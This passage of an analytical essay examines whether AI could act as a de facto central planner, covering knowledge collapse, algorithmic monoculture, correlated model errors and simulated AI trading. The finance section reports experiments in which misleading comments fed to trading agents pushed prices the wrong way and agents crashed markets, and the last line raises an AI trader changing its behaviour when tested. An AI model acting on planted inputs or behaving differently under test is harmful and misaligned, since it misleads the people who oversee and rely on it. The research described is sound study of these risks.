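He also admitted that nobody can test the theory in the cases that matter, because an observer would need to know beforehand what there was to discover. Researchers can only compare societies that use competition with those that don't. He thought history clearly favoured competition. The Soviet collapse is hard to interpret, however.

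*The Algorithmic Calculation Problem*, a preprint from February 2026, applies Hayek's argument to foundation models. It argues that these models only compress patterns from data that markets have produced. According to the preprint, they lack information about opportunity costs, meaning what people give up by using a resource one way instead of another, which only competitive bidding can reveal. It also finds that, among 127 AI firms, dependence on a model provider and frequent changes of direction help predict which survive. This finding doesn't test the main argument, because the survival of AI firms reveals little about whether a model could estimate opportunity costs.

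The sociologist Olessia Kirtchik raises a related doubt by asking whether a model built on pre-2008 market data could have predicted the financial crisis, according to INDEP's *Article By Olessia Kirtchik On Algorithmic Prediction And Economic Planning* (2026). But most human forecasters also failed to predict it.

AI discoveries in 2026 are strong evidence that models can do more than compress existing knowledge. In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (July 2026), the mathematician Terence Tao discusses a counterexample, found with an AI model, to a famous conjecture in algebra. He notes that it is extremely quick to verify but that a brute-force search would be very unlikely to find it. In November, OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* described new proteins that general-purpose models had designed. UA.News reported that month that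 about 11% of the designs bound to their targets.

These discoveries are real, but they are weak evidence that AI could replace entrepreneurs. Mathematicians had already stated the conjecture, and anyone with the training can check the counterexample. OpenAI's researchers had chosen the protein targets, and laboratory tests could show whether a design bound to one. Nobody can check in a laboratory whether a new kind of phone is worth making, because that depends on what buyers would give up for it and on what else its engineers and factories could have produced.

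Nearly nine in ten of the protein designs failed, and people found out which ones by making and testing them. A planner could similarly release fifty products in a few towns and make more of those that sell. It would need to charge for them, or people would take things they hardly wanted. It would also need to know what the materials were worth in other uses. AI could clearly help a planner invent the products, but it could also help competing firms invent theirs.

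### Stopping bad projects and funding odd ones

Trials are useful only if somebody stops the ones that fail. The Hungarian economist János Kornai said a firm has a "soft budget constraint" when it can expect a rescue if it spends more than it earns. Linz describes how Soviet managers, who didn't have to cover their costs from sales, continually asked for new investment. By the time a state committee had certified one project, the manager usually had another under way.

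The economists Mathias Dewatripont and Eric Maskin explained in 1995 why even a sensible planner may keep rescuing bad projects. Suppose a project costs $10 million to start. Halfway through, the engineers discover that it needs another $10 million and will bring in only $15 million. It will lose $5 million overall, but the first $10 million is already spent, so finishing it leaves the planner $5 million better off than abandoning it. A planner that calculates correctly will pay to finish it. Managers can predict this, so they have little reason to avoid bad projects.

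Faster computers don't solve this, because each rescue is the right choice at the time. The planner would need to commit in advance to refusing rescues. A small bank with no money left has to refuse, although governments rescued large banks in 2008. An AI planner might keep such a commitment better than a minister if nobody could change its rules. But then nobody could stop it from closing factories that were worth finishing.

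De facto planning could have the opposite fault of stopping good ideas too early. Suppose each of ten lenders has a 10% chance of backing an unusual idea. If they judge independently, the inventor has a 65% chance of finding at least one backer. If all ten follow the same model and so make the same decision, her chance is 10%.

### How reliance on AI could erode shared knowledge

People may also stop producing some of the knowledge that a planner's models learn from. *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) uses a mathematical model to show how this could happen even if AI gives excellent advice.

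In their model, a good decision needs general knowledge, such as how a disease works, and knowledge of the particular case, such as a patient's symptoms. Knowing the symptoms is useless to a doctor who doesn't understand the disease. When people study their own case, they also learn something general, a little of which adds to the knowledge everyone shares. But each person gains almost nothing from that contribution, so they study only as much as their own case requires.

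An AI agent now gives them good advice about the case. They gain less from studying, so they do less of it and add less to the common stock. With less general knowledge available, studying becomes less useful to the people who come after them, who study even less. In simplified notation, the stock changes like this:

1/Xₙₑₓₜ = 1/(X + kE) + s

X is how precise the community's general knowledge is, E is how much effort each person puts into studying, k is how much that effort adds, and s is how much the world changes from one period to the next. Suppose X starts at 1 and s is 0.5. If kE is 1, X stays at 1. If AI advice halves people's effort, X falls to 0.86 in the next period, which discourages the next group from studying.

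Whether knowledge disappears depends on how strongly people's effort responds to the benefit of studying. In the model, the burden of effort E is Eᵅ/α. If α is below 1.25, a 1% fall in the benefit of studying cuts effort by more than 4%, and a community whose general knowledge has fallen close to zero can't recover. If the AI's advice also becomes accurate enough, every community ends up with no general knowledge. When people respond less strongly, knowledge shrinks but doesn't vanish. In either case, advice that helps each person today can leave later people worse off.

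The MIT Stone Center's *Will AI lead to the collapse of collective knowledge?* (2026) describes a remedy that follows from the model. Governments would temporarily ban AI agents while people rebuilt the stock of knowledge, then permanently limit the accuracy of the agents' advice. *The tragedy of the cognitive commons* (2026) calls this politically infeasible, and it is hard to imagine a government ordering medical AI to give worse advice.

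That critique also points out that nobody has measured how strongly people's effort responds, although the main result depends on it. It also objects to the assumption that AI can't produce general knowledge, and the Jacobian counterexample supports this objection. Acemoglu and colleagues do consider a version in which AI adds knowledge. Some general knowledge then always survives, but the erosion continues unless AI can fully replace what people contribute. Robbins, in *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, objects that the model has no overlapping generations and argues that including them would change its main stability results.

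The real-world evidence so far is suggestive. *The tragedy of the cognitive commons* cites a 25% fall in public knowledge sharing on Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer one another's questions. The fall doesn't necessarily mean that programmers know less, especially if many of the missing questions were routine.

Better sharing of what people learn reduces the danger in the model, but *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge*, by Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, finds a disadvantage in gathering everything in one AI system. The paper compares a single global system with several local ones, each trained on data from nearby people or on one topic. The local systems improved learning in every modelled environment, and replacing them with the global system made people's beliefs less accurate about at least one thing.

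## Measuring whether a few models decide alike

Several AI systems can correct one another only if they make different mistakes. To test whether an economy has few independent models, a researcher has to count the providers that organisations rely on, then do the much harder work of measuring how often different providers' models go wrong in the same cases.

### Counting the providers

Economists measure concentration with the Herfindahl index, which adds up the squares of everyone's percentage share. If 100 lenders each make 1% of an economy's loans, each adds 1² = 1, so the index is 100. Now suppose they all follow one of four models, which decide 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% of the loans. Counted by model, the index is

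40² + 30² + 20² + 10² = 3,000

A monopoly would score 10,000. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized decision-makers that would produce the same score. Here that number falls from 100 to 3.3. Under the 2023 US merger guidelines, a market that scores above 1,800 is highly concentrated.

Real AI providers score higher on the index than the four invented models. Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, estimates in its November report *2026* (2026) how businesses divide their spending on direct access to models. Anthropic had 55%, OpenAI 31% and Google 9%, compared with 40%, 27% and 21% a year earlier. Those three companies alone bring the index to about 4,070, up from 2,770. The new figure is equivalent to about two and a half providers of equal size.

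The market would look less concentrated if it were measured by use instead of spending. According to Menlo Ventures, open-source models, which firms can run on their own machines, received 4% of the spending but did 19% of the work, up from 11% a year earlier. A firm that runs its own copy can't lose access if the developer raises its prices, but it still relies on the same judgement as every other firm running that model.

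*New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (Kharazian, 2026) reports that in October 44.8% of the American businesses that use the payments company Ramp paid Anthropic, 40.6% paid OpenAI and 6.3% paid SpaceXAI. The data cover more than 85,000 businesses, according to *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026). A business can pay several providers, so these percentages aren't market shares. Only 56.8% paid for any AI, so at least 28.6%, or about half of those that paid for AI, paid both Anthropic and OpenAI. Having a second supplier already should make it easier for these businesses to leave the first.

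Neither source covers consumers, and both contain little information about who allocates capital or freight. Kharazian found that 1% of businesses provide 80% of Anthropic's and OpenAI's revenue from Ramp's customers, and that engineering teams account for 72% of the AI spending he could classify by department. Shares of spending therefore mostly show which models write software. A banking regulator would need to know what share of loans each model decides, and a transport ministry would need to know what share of cargo each one routes.

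### How much another opinion adds

Four AI providers may give fewer than four independent opinions. Suppose n forecasters each predict next year's price of tin. Each forecaster's errors average zero over time and have variance σ², which is their average squared size. The correlation between any two forecasters' errors is ρ, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they always match.

If a buyer averages the forecasts, the variance of the average's error is

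(1/n²) × [nσ² + n(n − 1)ρσ²] = σ² × [1 + (n − 1)ρ] / n

The nσ² comes from the forecasters' individual errors. The rest comes from the n(n − 1) ways of pairing one forecaster with another, each of which adds ρσ² because the two tend to err together. An average of m independent forecasters would have a variance of σ²/m. Setting the two equal and solving for m gives the effective number of forecasters:

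m = n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) traces this formula to Leslie Kish's 1965 work on survey sampling. With 100 forecasters and a correlation of 0.5, m is 100/50.5, or about 2. More forecasters would hardly help:

| Correlation | 3 forecasters | 10 forecasters | 100 forecasters | No limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.5 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
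| 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.25 |

At a correlation of 0.5, half of each forecaster's variance comes from something they all share, perhaps the same mistaken report about a mine. Averaging removes the other half but leaves the shared half, however many people join.

The same reasoning can combine the two measurements. If lenders that use the same model make identical errors, and errors from different models have correlation ρ, the effective number is

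1 / [H + ρ(1 − H)]

where H is the Herfindahl index divided by 10,000. The four invented models have an H of 0.3. With a correlation of 0.5 between models, the 100 lenders are worth about 1.5 independent ones.

### When a better algorithm makes everyone worse off

Using one excellent model is often better than using a hundred poor ones, but *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) proved that a shared algorithm can lower the total quality of decisions even when it is more accurate than each method it replaces.

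In their model, two firms each want to hire one person. Each firm can rank the candidates with its own recruiter or with an algorithm that gives both firms the same ranking. The firms then hire in random order, each taking the highest-ranked candidate on its list who is still available.

Suppose there are three candidates, worth 10, 5 and 0 to either firm. A recruiter puts the best one first 57% of the time, and the algorithm does so 59% of the time. Under one of the ranking models in the paper, each firm can expect to hire someone worth this much:

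| | Rival uses its recruiter | Rival uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Firm uses its recruiter | 6.21 | 6.15 |
| Firm uses the algorithm | 6.36 | 6.17 |

A firm gains by choosing the algorithm, whatever its rival does. So both firms choose it, and both end up with 6.17 instead of the 6.21 they could have had.

The loss comes from the firm that hires second. If both firms use the algorithm, the second firm has to take the second name on the list because its rival has hired the first. If the second firm uses its own recruiter, it gets that recruiter's first choice, unless the rival has already hired that person. When two equally good lists disagree about who is best, the first name on either list is better, on average, than the second name on the same list.

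The loss in this example is less than 1%, and it depends on the algorithm being only slightly better than a recruiter. If the algorithm put the best candidate first 61% of the time, the firms would do better by sharing it than by using two recruiters. Kleinberg and Raghavan give a case in which the loss is about 4%, and another ranking model in which sharing makes no difference. Their theorem shows that sharing a more accurate model can do harm, but not that it usually does.

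Later work limits how bad the outcome can be. In *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture*, Kleinberg (a different Kleinberg), Sinanaj and Tardos (2026) prove that, with any number of firms and sources of advice, firms choosing for themselves always achieve at least half the best possible total, as long as each source is more likely than not to rank any two candidates correctly. They call this reassuring, though half is a low minimum for an economy. The guarantee weakens if the sources are systematically biased, and disappears with enough bias.

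In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) argue that critics exaggerate another danger, that one algorithm will shut the same people out everywhere. If there are 90 jobs and 100 candidates, ten people go without a job whether the firms use one algorithm or ninety. This is a good point about jobs, but it applies less well to credit, because a bank that turns down a canning firm need not lend the money to anyone else. If every bank lends only to firms above a fixed score, a firm has more chances of a loan when the banks score it differently. Hedden and Raghavan accept this reasoning for firms that hire everyone above a fixed score, but reply that it assumes more jobs exist when algorithms differ. They take more seriously the loss of information from using only one algorithm, although a single system that combined many algorithms could in principle avoid it.

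### Do different models make the same mistakes?

Researchers measuring ρ have to look at errors, because models can also agree by being right, and two perfect models would agree every time.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, looked at multiple-choice questions that two models both got wrong, and counted how often they picked the same wrong answer. They used results from two public leaderboards:

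| | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

Models from the same company made more similar errors, and so did more accurate models, even after the researchers accounted for shared companies and, where they knew it, shared designs. If that continues, better models will offer less variety. One pair, from Google and the company Writer, gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions they both missed, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them. Such a pair should probably count as one model, even though the two would appear separately in a list of providers.

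They also had 20 models rate 60 real résumés for 30 jobs, and used the ratings to simulate hiring. In one simulation, up to 20 firms filled the same kind of job, and each interviewed its top quarter of applicants. If 20 firms had judged independently, only 0.3% of applicants would have got no interview. When each firm used a different model, about 20% got none, far fewer than the 75% who would have got none if every firm had used the same model. Some of the applicants whom every model rejected may have been unsuitable.

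When each firm could hire only one person, employers did worst if they all used the same randomly chosen model. They did best with the latest model from each AI company. Those models made more similar errors than a random selection did, but their greater accuracy more than made up for it. Applicants who found work were more likely to get a job they preferred when all the firms used one model, because the same people received most of the offers and could choose between them.

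Other researchers have calculated effective numbers directly. In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026) had ten copies of one small model, Llama 3.1 8B, bet against each other on the answers to questions. The copies' errors had a correlation of 0.70, and together the ten were no more accurate than one copy. They were equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters, and forty copies were equivalent to only about 1.5.

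These were copies of a single model answering questions from a test built around popular misconceptions, so the result is weak evidence about how rival companies' models would forecast real events. When Begin and colleagues compared four small models from different developers, the correlation was 0.40, which would make ten forecasters equivalent to 2.2 independent ones. Copies that they told to play different roles, such as a sceptic or a subject expert, were also less correlated, at 0.44. Firms that give the same model different instructions are therefore not quite one decision-maker, and a Herfindahl index that counts them as one overstates the concentration.

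They also traced part of the similarity to preference training, in which developers adjust a model towards the answers people prefer. For one model family, this training raised the correlation between copies from 0.56 to 0.80. Most leading developers use some form of it, but the experiment doesn't show that it makes different companies' models more alike.

Panels of different models do somewhat better than copies of one model. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that nine models judging the same answers were worth between 2.2 and 2.5 independent votes, and that adding more models like them could not raise the total above about 2.6. The best single judge matched or beat the panel except on one dataset, where the panel was ahead by 0.2 percentage points. In *Detecting Cryptographically Relevant Software Packages with Collaborative LLMs* (2026), five models classifying software were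 worth 1.6 independent votes.

### Forecasts on Metaculus

In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) gave GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, all now outdated, 568 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus, a website where people forecast real events such as elections. He calculated each model's error by subtracting the outcome, 1 for yes and 0 for no, from its forecast. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77. By the formula above, the three models are equivalent to about 1.2 independent forecasters, though Spiro puts the figure at 1.3.

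The questions closed between 2019 and 2025, so the models might have learned some of the answers in training. When Spiro removed the 27% of questions that all three models had answered correctly with great confidence, the correlation barely changed.

But some of the correlation comes from the events themselves. If two forecasters give every coin toss a 50% chance of heads, their errors always match, so the correlation is 1 even though neither has made a mistake. Similarly, a surprising election result makes every sensible forecaster wrong in the same direction. Spiro cites correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters, which suggests that the models really are more alike than people. A fairer comparison would use people's individual forecasts on the same 568 questions.

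Combining models may still help if their errors differ enough. *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (2026) argues that a group of models gains from members whose errors offset one another, not just from more forecasts. The paper used yes-or-no questions from a 2025 Metaculus tournament.

Spiro also looked for signs that the models' biases were spreading to people. He took 179 questions that were open when ChatGPT appeared in November 2022 and compared the crowd's forecasts before and after. The crowd moved towards the models' later forecasts, but it also moved towards the truth. Once he allowed for that, he found no significant influence from the models.

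This is weak evidence that people are immune. The study had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect as large as the one it estimated. Metaculus forecasters are also unusually skilled. The crowd's average squared error was about half that of the best model, so its members had little reason to defer to a model, whereas a busy loan officer might have more.

Spiro's last test compared the topics on which people and models were most biased. Before ChatGPT's release, people overestimated the chances of events in much the same topics as the models do, with a correlation of 0.87. Afterwards the correlation was −0.28, but with only five topics the change could easily be chance. Spiro interprets the results to mean that the models learned their biases from what people had written. If so, a forecaster who consults a model may get an estimate with the same error as their own and take the agreement as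 confirmation.

### What independence would look like

All these studies compare how often models agree with how often independent models would be expected to agree. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, Garg and Raghavan, 2026) shows that whether models appear to decide alike can depend almost entirely on the expected rate chosen. Its criticism carries extra weight because Garg co-wrote the study of correlated errors and Raghavan helped prove the 2021 theorem.

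The simplest baseline uses only each model's overall accuracy. If two independent models each answer half of all questions correctly, one might expect both to be right on a quarter of the questions and both to be wrong on another quarter, so that they are right or wrong together 50% of the time. But suppose half the questions are easy and each model gets 90% of them right, while the other half are hard and each gets 10% right. Even if the models have nothing else in common, they will be right or wrong together 82% of the time. Their errors will have a correlation of 0.64, and by the formula, 100 such models will be equivalent to about 1.6 independent ones.

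Jo and colleagues therefore added difficulty to the baseline. They gave each question i a difficulty setting dᵢ and a number aᵢ for how well it separates strong models from weak ones, and gave each model j an ability θⱼ:

P(model j answers question i correctly) = Φ(aᵢθⱼ + dᵢ)

Φ is again the cumulative normal distribution, and a higher dᵢ means an easier question. The researchers estimated all these numbers from the answers on the same two leaderboards Kim and colleagues used, then checked whether models still agreed more than the formula predicted. The excess agreement shrank greatly, and for some pairs of models it became slightly negative.

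Their second experiment shows why finding little excess agreement doesn't rule out a monoculture. Using only OpenAI's models, they again found almost no excess agreement. When they added other companies' models to the data, excess agreement appeared among OpenAI's models. Nobody measures difficulty separately, so a question counts as hard if most of the models in the study get it wrong. If all of them come from one company, a question they get wrong because of a shared blind spot also counts as hard, which makes monoculture most difficult to detect where it is strongest.

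Jo and colleagues prove that for any pattern of right and wrong answers, some sufficiently detailed baseline makes the models look independent. More data of the same kind therefore can't settle whether they are independent. Researchers have to choose which kinds of agreement to treat as normal and justify their choice. Jo and colleagues recommend using a varied set of models and questions, trying several reasonable baselines, and investigating any differences in the results.

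The models on the Hugging Face leaderboard fell into two groups, which corresponded much more closely to who developed the models than to which subjects they were good at. Jo and colleagues concluded that there is some monoculture among these models. Apart from overall ability, the models on the Helm leaderboard differed too little for the researchers to tell whether the same was true there.

The right baseline depends on what a regulator wants to know. The simple correlation is the better guide to how much banks could lose at once, because loans that fail together do the same damage whether the cases were hard or the models shared a blind spot. To find out whether more variety would help, she has to adjust for how hard the cases were, because variety doesn't prevent mistakes that everyone would make, as when a mine floods without warning and a hundred separate loan officers would misjudge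 the canning firm too.

She could separate the two by giving the same old loan files to the banks' models and to loan officers who work without AI. Each bank should run its full system, with its own instructions and data, since those can make copies of one model behave differently. The files would have to cover loans the banks made, so that she knows who repaid. If the officers' errors had a correlation of 0.2 and the models' errors 0.6, a hundred lenders would be equivalent to 4.8 independent ones if officers made the decisions and 1.7 if models did. The files that nearly all the models misjudged, but on which the officers were divided, would show her where the models share a weakness.

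## Finance

Finance allocates capital and risk. Capital goes from people with savings to people who want to build or buy something, such as a canning line or a house, and each loan file ends in a decision about where it goes. Risk goes to whoever agrees to bear it for a fee. The owner of the canning firm, for example, can insure his factory against fire or sign a contract that fixes next year's price of tin. Under that contract, the other party loses money if tin becomes more expensive.

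Forecasts strongly affect where capital goes. Suppose a bank can earn 5% on government bonds and gets nothing back from a borrower that fails. If 4% of firms like the canner fail within a year, the bank has to charge about 9.4% on a one-year loan to match the return on bonds. If its model puts the failure rate at 8%, it has to charge about 14.1%, and the new canning line may no longer be worth building.

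A model can advise the loan officer who sets a loan's interest rate, or it can set the rate itself. In trading, it can also place the order. Conventional algorithms have executed trades for many years, but they follow rules that somebody wrote down.

### What British firms let AI do

In October, the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates how financial firms behave, published their fourth survey of the industry, the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026). According to DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026), 86% of the 196 firms that responded used AI, compared with 75% in 2024, although the two surveys covered different firms. The 105 firms that completed the full questionnaire also described what their AI agents do:

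| Use of AI agents | Share of firms |
|---|---|
| Supporting people's decisions | 80% |
| Carrying out actions within fixed rules | 46% |
| Acting alone, with human approval for some actions | 22% |
| Starting and carrying out actions with little human involvement | 2% |

No more than 9% expected to use agents to execute trades, start payments or approve outcomes for customers within the next year. Four of the largest firms, JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater, don't let AI decide trades by itself, according to a *Financial Times* story summarised by the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (Phoenix) in *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026).

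The 2% figure is reassuring, but "decision support" is a broad category that covers both a loan officer who weighs a model's advice against her own reading of the file and one who accepts it 99 times out of 100. A bank could find out which kind it employs by recording how often its staff override the model and how often they are right when they do.

British firms also depend heavily on outside suppliers for AI. DIGIT reports that suppliers provided 39% of the AI systems in the survey, but 53% of those that firms considered most important, up from 35% two years earlier. According to Phoenix, only 24% of firms said they understood these outside systems in depth, and 81% relied mainly on the suppliers' assurances about safety.

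The three largest cloud and computing providers accounted for 79% of the relationships that firms reported. This figure measures shared infrastructure more than shared judgement. Two banks that rent space in the same data centre will both stop working if it fails, but they can run different models there and reach different decisions about the same firm. The share held by the top three model providers is more relevant, and it was 44% in the 2024 survey, according to CMS's *BoE/FCA*. That figure is out of date. Foundation models made up 17% of AI uses in the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), while generative AI, a largely overlapping category, made up 56% of reported systems in 2026.

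### Accounts that AI agents can trade

Ordinary investors can already give an AI agent more freedom than most banks give theirs. In May, Bloomberg's *Robinhood Launches AI Stock Trading, Purchases on Credit Cards* (2026) reported that the American broker Robinhood would let customers direct agents to trade shares for them. The agent can spend only the money that the customer puts into a separate account.

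Robinhood customers bring their own AI agent, such as Claude, ChatGPT or Grok, according to the company's *Agentic Trading overview*. The agent can read all of a customer's Robinhood accounts but can trade only in a separate account. Customers can review each order first or let the agent trade without asking. They are responsible for the results either way, and Robinhood warns that AI-driven strategies may be "difficult to monitor or stop in real time". Robinhood had reported more than 150,000 of these separate accounts by September (Wang and Saxena, 2026, *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*), though this count gives little indication of how much money the agents control.

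These accounts also fall short of central planning, but for a different reason than the banks. An account meets the default execution condition as soon as the customer turns off approval, and most customers probably use one of a few well-known models. But customers can easily leave by connecting another agent or going back to trading by hand.

At the banks, people still approve the trades. The banks would find it harder to stop using a model, especially a bank that had built its credit scoring on an outside system it didn't understand. Neither group meets all three conditions today. A bank could come closer to meeting them without changing its policy on autonomy if its staff gradually stopped disagreeing with the model.

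### Better models that trade alike

Researchers have used simulated markets to study what would happen if AI decided the trades. In *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, Ross, So and colleagues (2026) first measured how similarly different models trade. They divided each model's trading into two parts. One part corrects the price. For example, if a share is worth $120 and sells for $100, buying it pushes the price towards $120. The other part responds to everything else that influences the model, such as a recent trend or an analyst's opinion.

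Seven models each responded to 64 scenarios, which varied the gap between price and value, the recent trend, price volatility and analysts' views. The researchers ran each scenario five times and averaged the trades. They then removed the part of the trades that the gap could explain and compared the remainder for all 21 pairs of models.

Two models' remaining trades were more alike when the models were more capable. Capability and having the same developer together explained 47.5% of the variation in similarity between pairs using one general measure of ability, and 58% using another. Having the same developer made no significant difference. About half of a single model's remaining variance was shared with other models, so by the formula for correlated errors, even an unlimited number of such models would be worth only about two independent ones.

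The 21 pairs are weaker evidence than their number suggests, because each model appears in six of them. The agreement that remains after removing the gap also may not be a mistake. Two good analysts who both notice a rising trend will trade alike, while a weak model that responds almost at random will look independent. The result may therefore partly reflect better models being less erratic. Its interpretation depends on what researchers count as normal agreement, as with the leaderboards that Jo and colleagues examined.

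Ross and colleagues then simulated a market in a single share over 100 rounds. The share was worth $100 at first, $120 after a third of the rounds and $90 after two-thirds. Some of the traders were AI models and the rest were noise traders, who buy and sell at random. With each of three models, the price stayed closer to the true value as AI traders replaced noise traders. When all the traders were AI models, the average error was:

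| Model | Strength of reaction to a gap | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite | 1.51 | $1.33 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.25 | $1.69 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.15 | $2.10 |

Trading alike helped here because all the traders pushed the price in the right direction. The most capable of the three models did worst because it traded most cautiously. But the AI traders had a great advantage over real investors because they saw the share's approximate value in every round, while real investors disagree about what a share is worth.

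In the last experiment, every AI trader also read eight comments in each round. In one version, the comments were the usual mix of good and bad news, and the models still beat the noise traders. In the other, all eight comments claimed that the displayed value was 25% to 30% too high. When the share's value jumped to $120, a trader who believed the comments would have valued it at $92 to $96. If the price was still $100, that trader would have sold the share for less than it was worth.

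In markets with only AI traders, the misleading comments raised the average error to five to seven times the level in markets with only noise traders. All the models' trades had pushed the price the right way under the ordinary comments, but only 68% of Gemini's, 54% of Claude Haiku's and 42% of Claude Sonnet's did under the misleading ones. The noise traders did better because they read nothing, so their mistakes tended to cancel out.

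The experiment had no human traders, though eight unanimous comments would probably mislead many people as well. In a real market, somebody with better information could also profit by buying from the sellers. The experiment's figure of five to seven times is therefore a poor estimate of how wrong a stock exchange might be. The experiment is more useful as a warning that models need different sources of information to provide a variety of opinions. A pension fund could consult four models made by four companies and still get the same opinion from each if they all relied on the same news service.

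### A crash with 400 AI agents

Every trader can also see a falling price at the same time. Wang and Saxena tested how three newer models, GPT-5.6 Luna, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash, traded a single position, then simulated a market with hundreds of agents that made decisions in the same way. They recreated a fall about as large as the Flash Crash of May 2010, when automated trading briefly wiped nearly $1 trillion off the value of American shares. The price fell by 9.2% without the AI agents. It fell by 17.3% with 400 agents that sold as prices fell, because each sale lowered the price and gave other agents a reason to sell.

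False news could start a crash even when prices had not already fallen. All three models sold everything they held in response to a false report, and their orders arrived together because the agents decided at nearly the same moment.

Two kinds of safeguard removed both effects: an automatic halt that froze an agent's orders without consulting the model, and a hard limit on losses that the model couldn't override. The trading pause that American exchanges already use for large stocks never started in the runs with false news, so somebody else would have to add these limits. Wang and Saxena also reviewed 15 academic designs for trading agents and found that none described a halt that worked without the model. None of the seven with published code enforced a limit on losses or positions outside the model. Commercial brokers may do better. Robinhood's separate account, for instance, caps what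 a customer can lose, but it doesn't stop thousands of agents from selling at once.

The number 400 can't be taken as a danger level for real markets, because the effect depends on how much the agents hold compared with everyone else, and these agents all decided in the same way at the same time. The 150,000 accounts at Robinhood belong to people who own different shares and give different instructions to different models. These accounts could hardly move a large company's share price unless they held a lot of its shares, but they could move the price of a rarely traded share more easily.

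In a June speech, Bank of England deputy governor Sarah Breeden warned that if many firms used AI agents trained in similar ways on similar data, the agents could "amplify volatility in stress" (Constantin, 2026, *Bank of England's Breeden warns AI agents could trigger market meltdowns*).

### Models that herd less than people

By contrast, *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI* (2025), by the Federal Reserve economists Anne Lundgaard Hansen and Seung Jung Lee, found that language models herded less than people. The economists used models to repeat classic laboratory studies of human traders, in which each trader receives a private clue about an asset's value and can see what earlier traders did. Traders herd when they ignore their own clue to follow the crowd. The models relied mostly on their own clues, but they did herd when explicitly guided to maximise profit, in situations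 where following the crowd was the best choice.

This result is compatible with the crashes in the other simulations, because traders can move together without copying one another. Ross and colleagues' AI traders sold together because they had all received the same comments. The Federal Reserve experiments gave each trader its own clue, which built in some independence. A bank's model takes many of its clues from company accounts, newswires and market data that its rivals' models also use, so following those clues would do little to keep the banks' decisions independent.

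Whether models calm a market also depends on which other traders are in it. Saxena, Pangallo and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Spirits* (led by a different Saxena), put 15 models through an experiment that other researchers had first run with people. In each of 50 rounds, six traders forecast the price of an asset, and their forecasts determined the price:

price = (average forecast + 3) / 1.05

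The 3 is the asset's average dividend per round, and 1.05 reflects an interest rate of 5%. The asset is worth 3/0.05 = 60, and if everyone forecasts 60, the price is 60. But if everyone forecasts 100, the price is 98.1. A shared optimistic forecast therefore raises the price almost to the forecast level, and the pull back towards 60 is weak.

People often produced bubbles in this market. Some models settled on a price of 60, as the researchers expected from earlier studies of language models. Others also produced bubbles, which the researchers defined as prices above 300 for at least three rounds in a row. When the researchers mixed different models, the same group could reach a stable price in one run and form a bubble in the next. Mixed groups sometimes formed bubbles even though only a minority of the models did so when trading with copies of themselves.

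The advanced models contributed to the problem by starting to follow trends when they traded among trend followers. This made sense for each model, because the experiment rewarded accurate forecasts, and in a rising market the accurate forecast is a higher price. Variety among forecasters therefore protects less here than in an ordinary poll, because when forecasts move the price, traders have good reason to adopt one another's errors.

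It is hard to know which of these effects would be strongest on a real exchange. A market with one asset offers investors nowhere else to put their money, which may make bubbles more likely. Real firms also give their models private data and their own instructions, and people who disagree with the crowd can bet against it. But real investors often trade with borrowed money, and lenders can force them to sell as prices fall.

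Real markets show that acting alike can be dangerous even without AI. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (November 2026) describes hedge funds that borrow heavily and use similar strategies in the government bonds of several countries. When some of these funds reduced their borrowing, it contributed to a rise in French bond yields, according to the Bank's market contacts. The effect on other countries' bonds was limited. If these funds took their strategies from one AI model, they would presumably act more alike, but they should be compared with today's funds, which were never fully independent.

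### Asymmetric understanding

The economist Markus Brunnermeier is more concerned that people won't be able to work out what AI traders are doing than that the traders will behave too much alike. He introduced the idea of "asymmetric understanding" in a paper for the central bankers' meeting at Jackson Hole in August, *Artificial Intelligence and the Brave New World in Finance* (Brunnermeier, 2026).

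Economists have long studied asymmetric information, as when the seller of a used car knows that the gearbox is failing and the buyer doesn't. Both of them understand what a gearbox is, and the buyer can pay a mechanic to look at it. No such check is available under asymmetric understanding, where AI agents have learned from so much human writing that they can predict how people will react, but people can't reliably predict the agents.

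Brunnermeier's example is a 2016 game of Go between DeepMind's program AlphaGo and the champion Lee Sedol. Expert commentators thought AlphaGo's 37th move was a mistake, but it helped AlphaGo win. Experts later worked out the logic of the move, so this asymmetry in understanding doesn't have to be permanent. But a market may move a long way before anyone works out the logic behind an AI's trades.

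It is sometimes safe to use something that nobody can explain. Aspirin went on sale in 1899, and scientists did not explain how it works until 1971. Doctors could still rely on it because its effects were stable and did not depend on whether anyone was testing it. An AI trader, however, might change its behaviour when tested.

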